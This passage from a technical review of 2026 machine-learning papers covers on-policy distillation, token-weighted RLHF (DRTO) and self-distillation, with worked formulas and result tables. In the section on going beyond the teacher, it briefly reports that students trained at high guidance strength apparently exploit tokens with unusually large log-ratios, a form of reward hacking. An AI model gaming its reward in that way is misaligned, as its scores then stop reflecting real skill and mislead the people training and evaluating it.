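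This remedy is easy to apply, but the experiment leaves two doubts about how well it works. First, the AIME scores here count a problem as solved if any of eight answers is right, but the earlier losses were in average accuracy across the eight. A student could solve more problems at least once and still be less reliable on each attempt. Second, the extra problems may have made the tests familiar to the student rather than teaching it to generalise. Xu and colleagues, who also trained on OpenR1 problems, treat AIME as in-domain for that reason.

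Another remedy, replay, adds prompts from other subjects and uses the original model as the teacher for them. The token-level reward then pulls the student back towards its old behaviour on those prompts while it learns the new task. When Wang and colleagues added coding prompts to the training of a GSM8K student, its average accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's 65.8%, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.2 points. Scores improved on only five of eight out-of-distribution tests.

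They also tried editing the student's weights after training. The method estimates which parts of the teacher's weight changes are missing from the student's, then moves the student's weights in the opposite direction. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 65.0%, slightly below the original model's.

### Giving difficult passages more weight

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) proposes a method, DRTO, meant to prepare a model for unfamiliar prompts by changing how much each part of an answer counts in training. DRTO builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which trains a model by PPO with an ordinary score for the finished answer and the implicit token rewards of a DPO-trained model. DRTO keeps these rewards, so it does not correct the implicit rewards' errors on reworded answers.

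DRTO cuts each answer into as many as eight spans, placing the cuts at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%. It then computes the average PPO loss in each span. At the start of an update, this loss is minus the average advantage, so a high loss means that the span turned out worse than expected. One version of the method replaces the average loss with

mean of the span losses + √ρ · standard deviation of the span losses

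where ρ is 0.1. Suppose an answer has four spans with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Ordinary averaging gives each span a quarter of the weight. With the added term, the last span gets 39% and the others about 20% each. A second version gives each span a weight proportional to exp(η · loss), with η chosen to keep the weights within a set KL divergence of the ordinary ones.

The researchers trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics prompts and tested it on several kinds of shift:

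| Test | Shift from training | RTO | DRTO, standard deviation | DRTO, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Smallest | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| GSM8K with a request for reasoning | Prompt format | 74.4% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| GSM8K in Spanish | Language | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| MATH-500 | Difficulty | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPQA | Science, graduate level | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

DRTO never did worse than RTO, but its largest gain was on the most familiar test. With the standard-deviation version, the gap between English and Spanish GSM8K grew from 7.2 points to 11.9. The results are therefore better evidence that DRTO improves the model generally than that it makes the model less sensitive to change. The theory is similarly limited, because it covers changes in how spans the model has already written are weighted, but not new languages or subjects.

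The token-level parts of the method seemed to help on harder problems. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 22.4% to 18.6% when DRTO weighted whole answers instead of spans, and to 14.2% without the token rewards.

DRTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on coding tests, from 60.6% to about 70% on MBPP and from 37.8% to about 40% on LiveCodeBench. Plain training on example solutions scored 69.4% and 40.5%, so part of these gains reflects a weak baseline.

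The comparison with RTO is also uneven because, in the published settings for mathematics, DRTO used half RTO's KL penalty and collected twice as many answers between rounds of updates. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences on Spanish and science questions could easily be due to chance.

### Going beyond the teacher

A stronger reward can push a student past its teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, vary the guidance strength, which is 1 in ordinary on-policy distillation. At other strengths, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the best student satisfies

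log π = log π_teacher + (strength − 1) · (log π_teacher − log π_ref)

With a strength above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction that training moved the teacher. Suppose the reference model gives the right year for the treaty 70.5% of the time and the teacher 85%. A strength of 1.25 sets a target of about 88%. If training had lowered the teacher's figure to 60%, the target would be 57%, so the method magnifies the teacher's mistakes as well as its improvements.

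Yang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, one for mathematics and one for coding, and used them as teachers. With ordinary distillation, students came close to their teachers. With a strength of 1.25, the mathematics student averaged 48.0% against its teacher's 46.0%, and the coding student averaged 62.1% against its teacher's 61.2%. A single student taught by both teachers also beat each teacher in that teacher's subject. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so undertraining doesn't explain the difference.

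A strength of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that students at this strength exploit tokens with unusually large log-ratios, a form of reward hacking. Answers also grew longer as the strength rose. The students were tested only on mathematics and coding, the subjects they were trained on, so outperforming the teacher on these tests does not show that they would do better on unfamiliar tasks.

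### Fewer kinds of correct answer

A model may need more than one way of solving a problem when conditions change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies distillation in which the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a correct answer to the question, usually one that the student wrote, and the teacher scores the student's other attempts token by token.

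They prove that the best model for a fixed teacher of this kind is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(m(y) / (1 + β))

Here m(y) measures how much a demonstration raises the teacher's probability of answer y, as a log-ratio averaged over the demonstrations. It replaces the reward, but it can differ between correct answers. Suppose one correct method is twice as likely as another. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any correct answer would ideally keep that ratio. If a typical demonstration makes the more common method 3 times as likely and the other 1.5 times as likely, self-distillation with β = 0 doubles the ratio to four to one.

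In the first experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to find routes through graphs with several valid paths, some shorter and easier than others. Self-distillation did well on familiar graphs, and on larger ones its single attempts were more accurate than those of any other method. But it failed completely on a test that blocked some of the routes, a test that only models that had learned varied routes in training could solve.

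On science questions, the loss of variety appeared when a model had several attempts:

| Model | Method | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

These are averages over three training runs and four subjects. In the route-finding task, giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models did not restore the student's variety. Adding a bonus to GRPO for different routes increased variety and improved results on the blocked graphs.

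The experiments cover only teachers that see sampled correct answers, so they do not show that other teachers have the same effect. Token-level entropy would not have revealed the problem on the science questions, because the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models even though their extra attempts solved fewer new questions.
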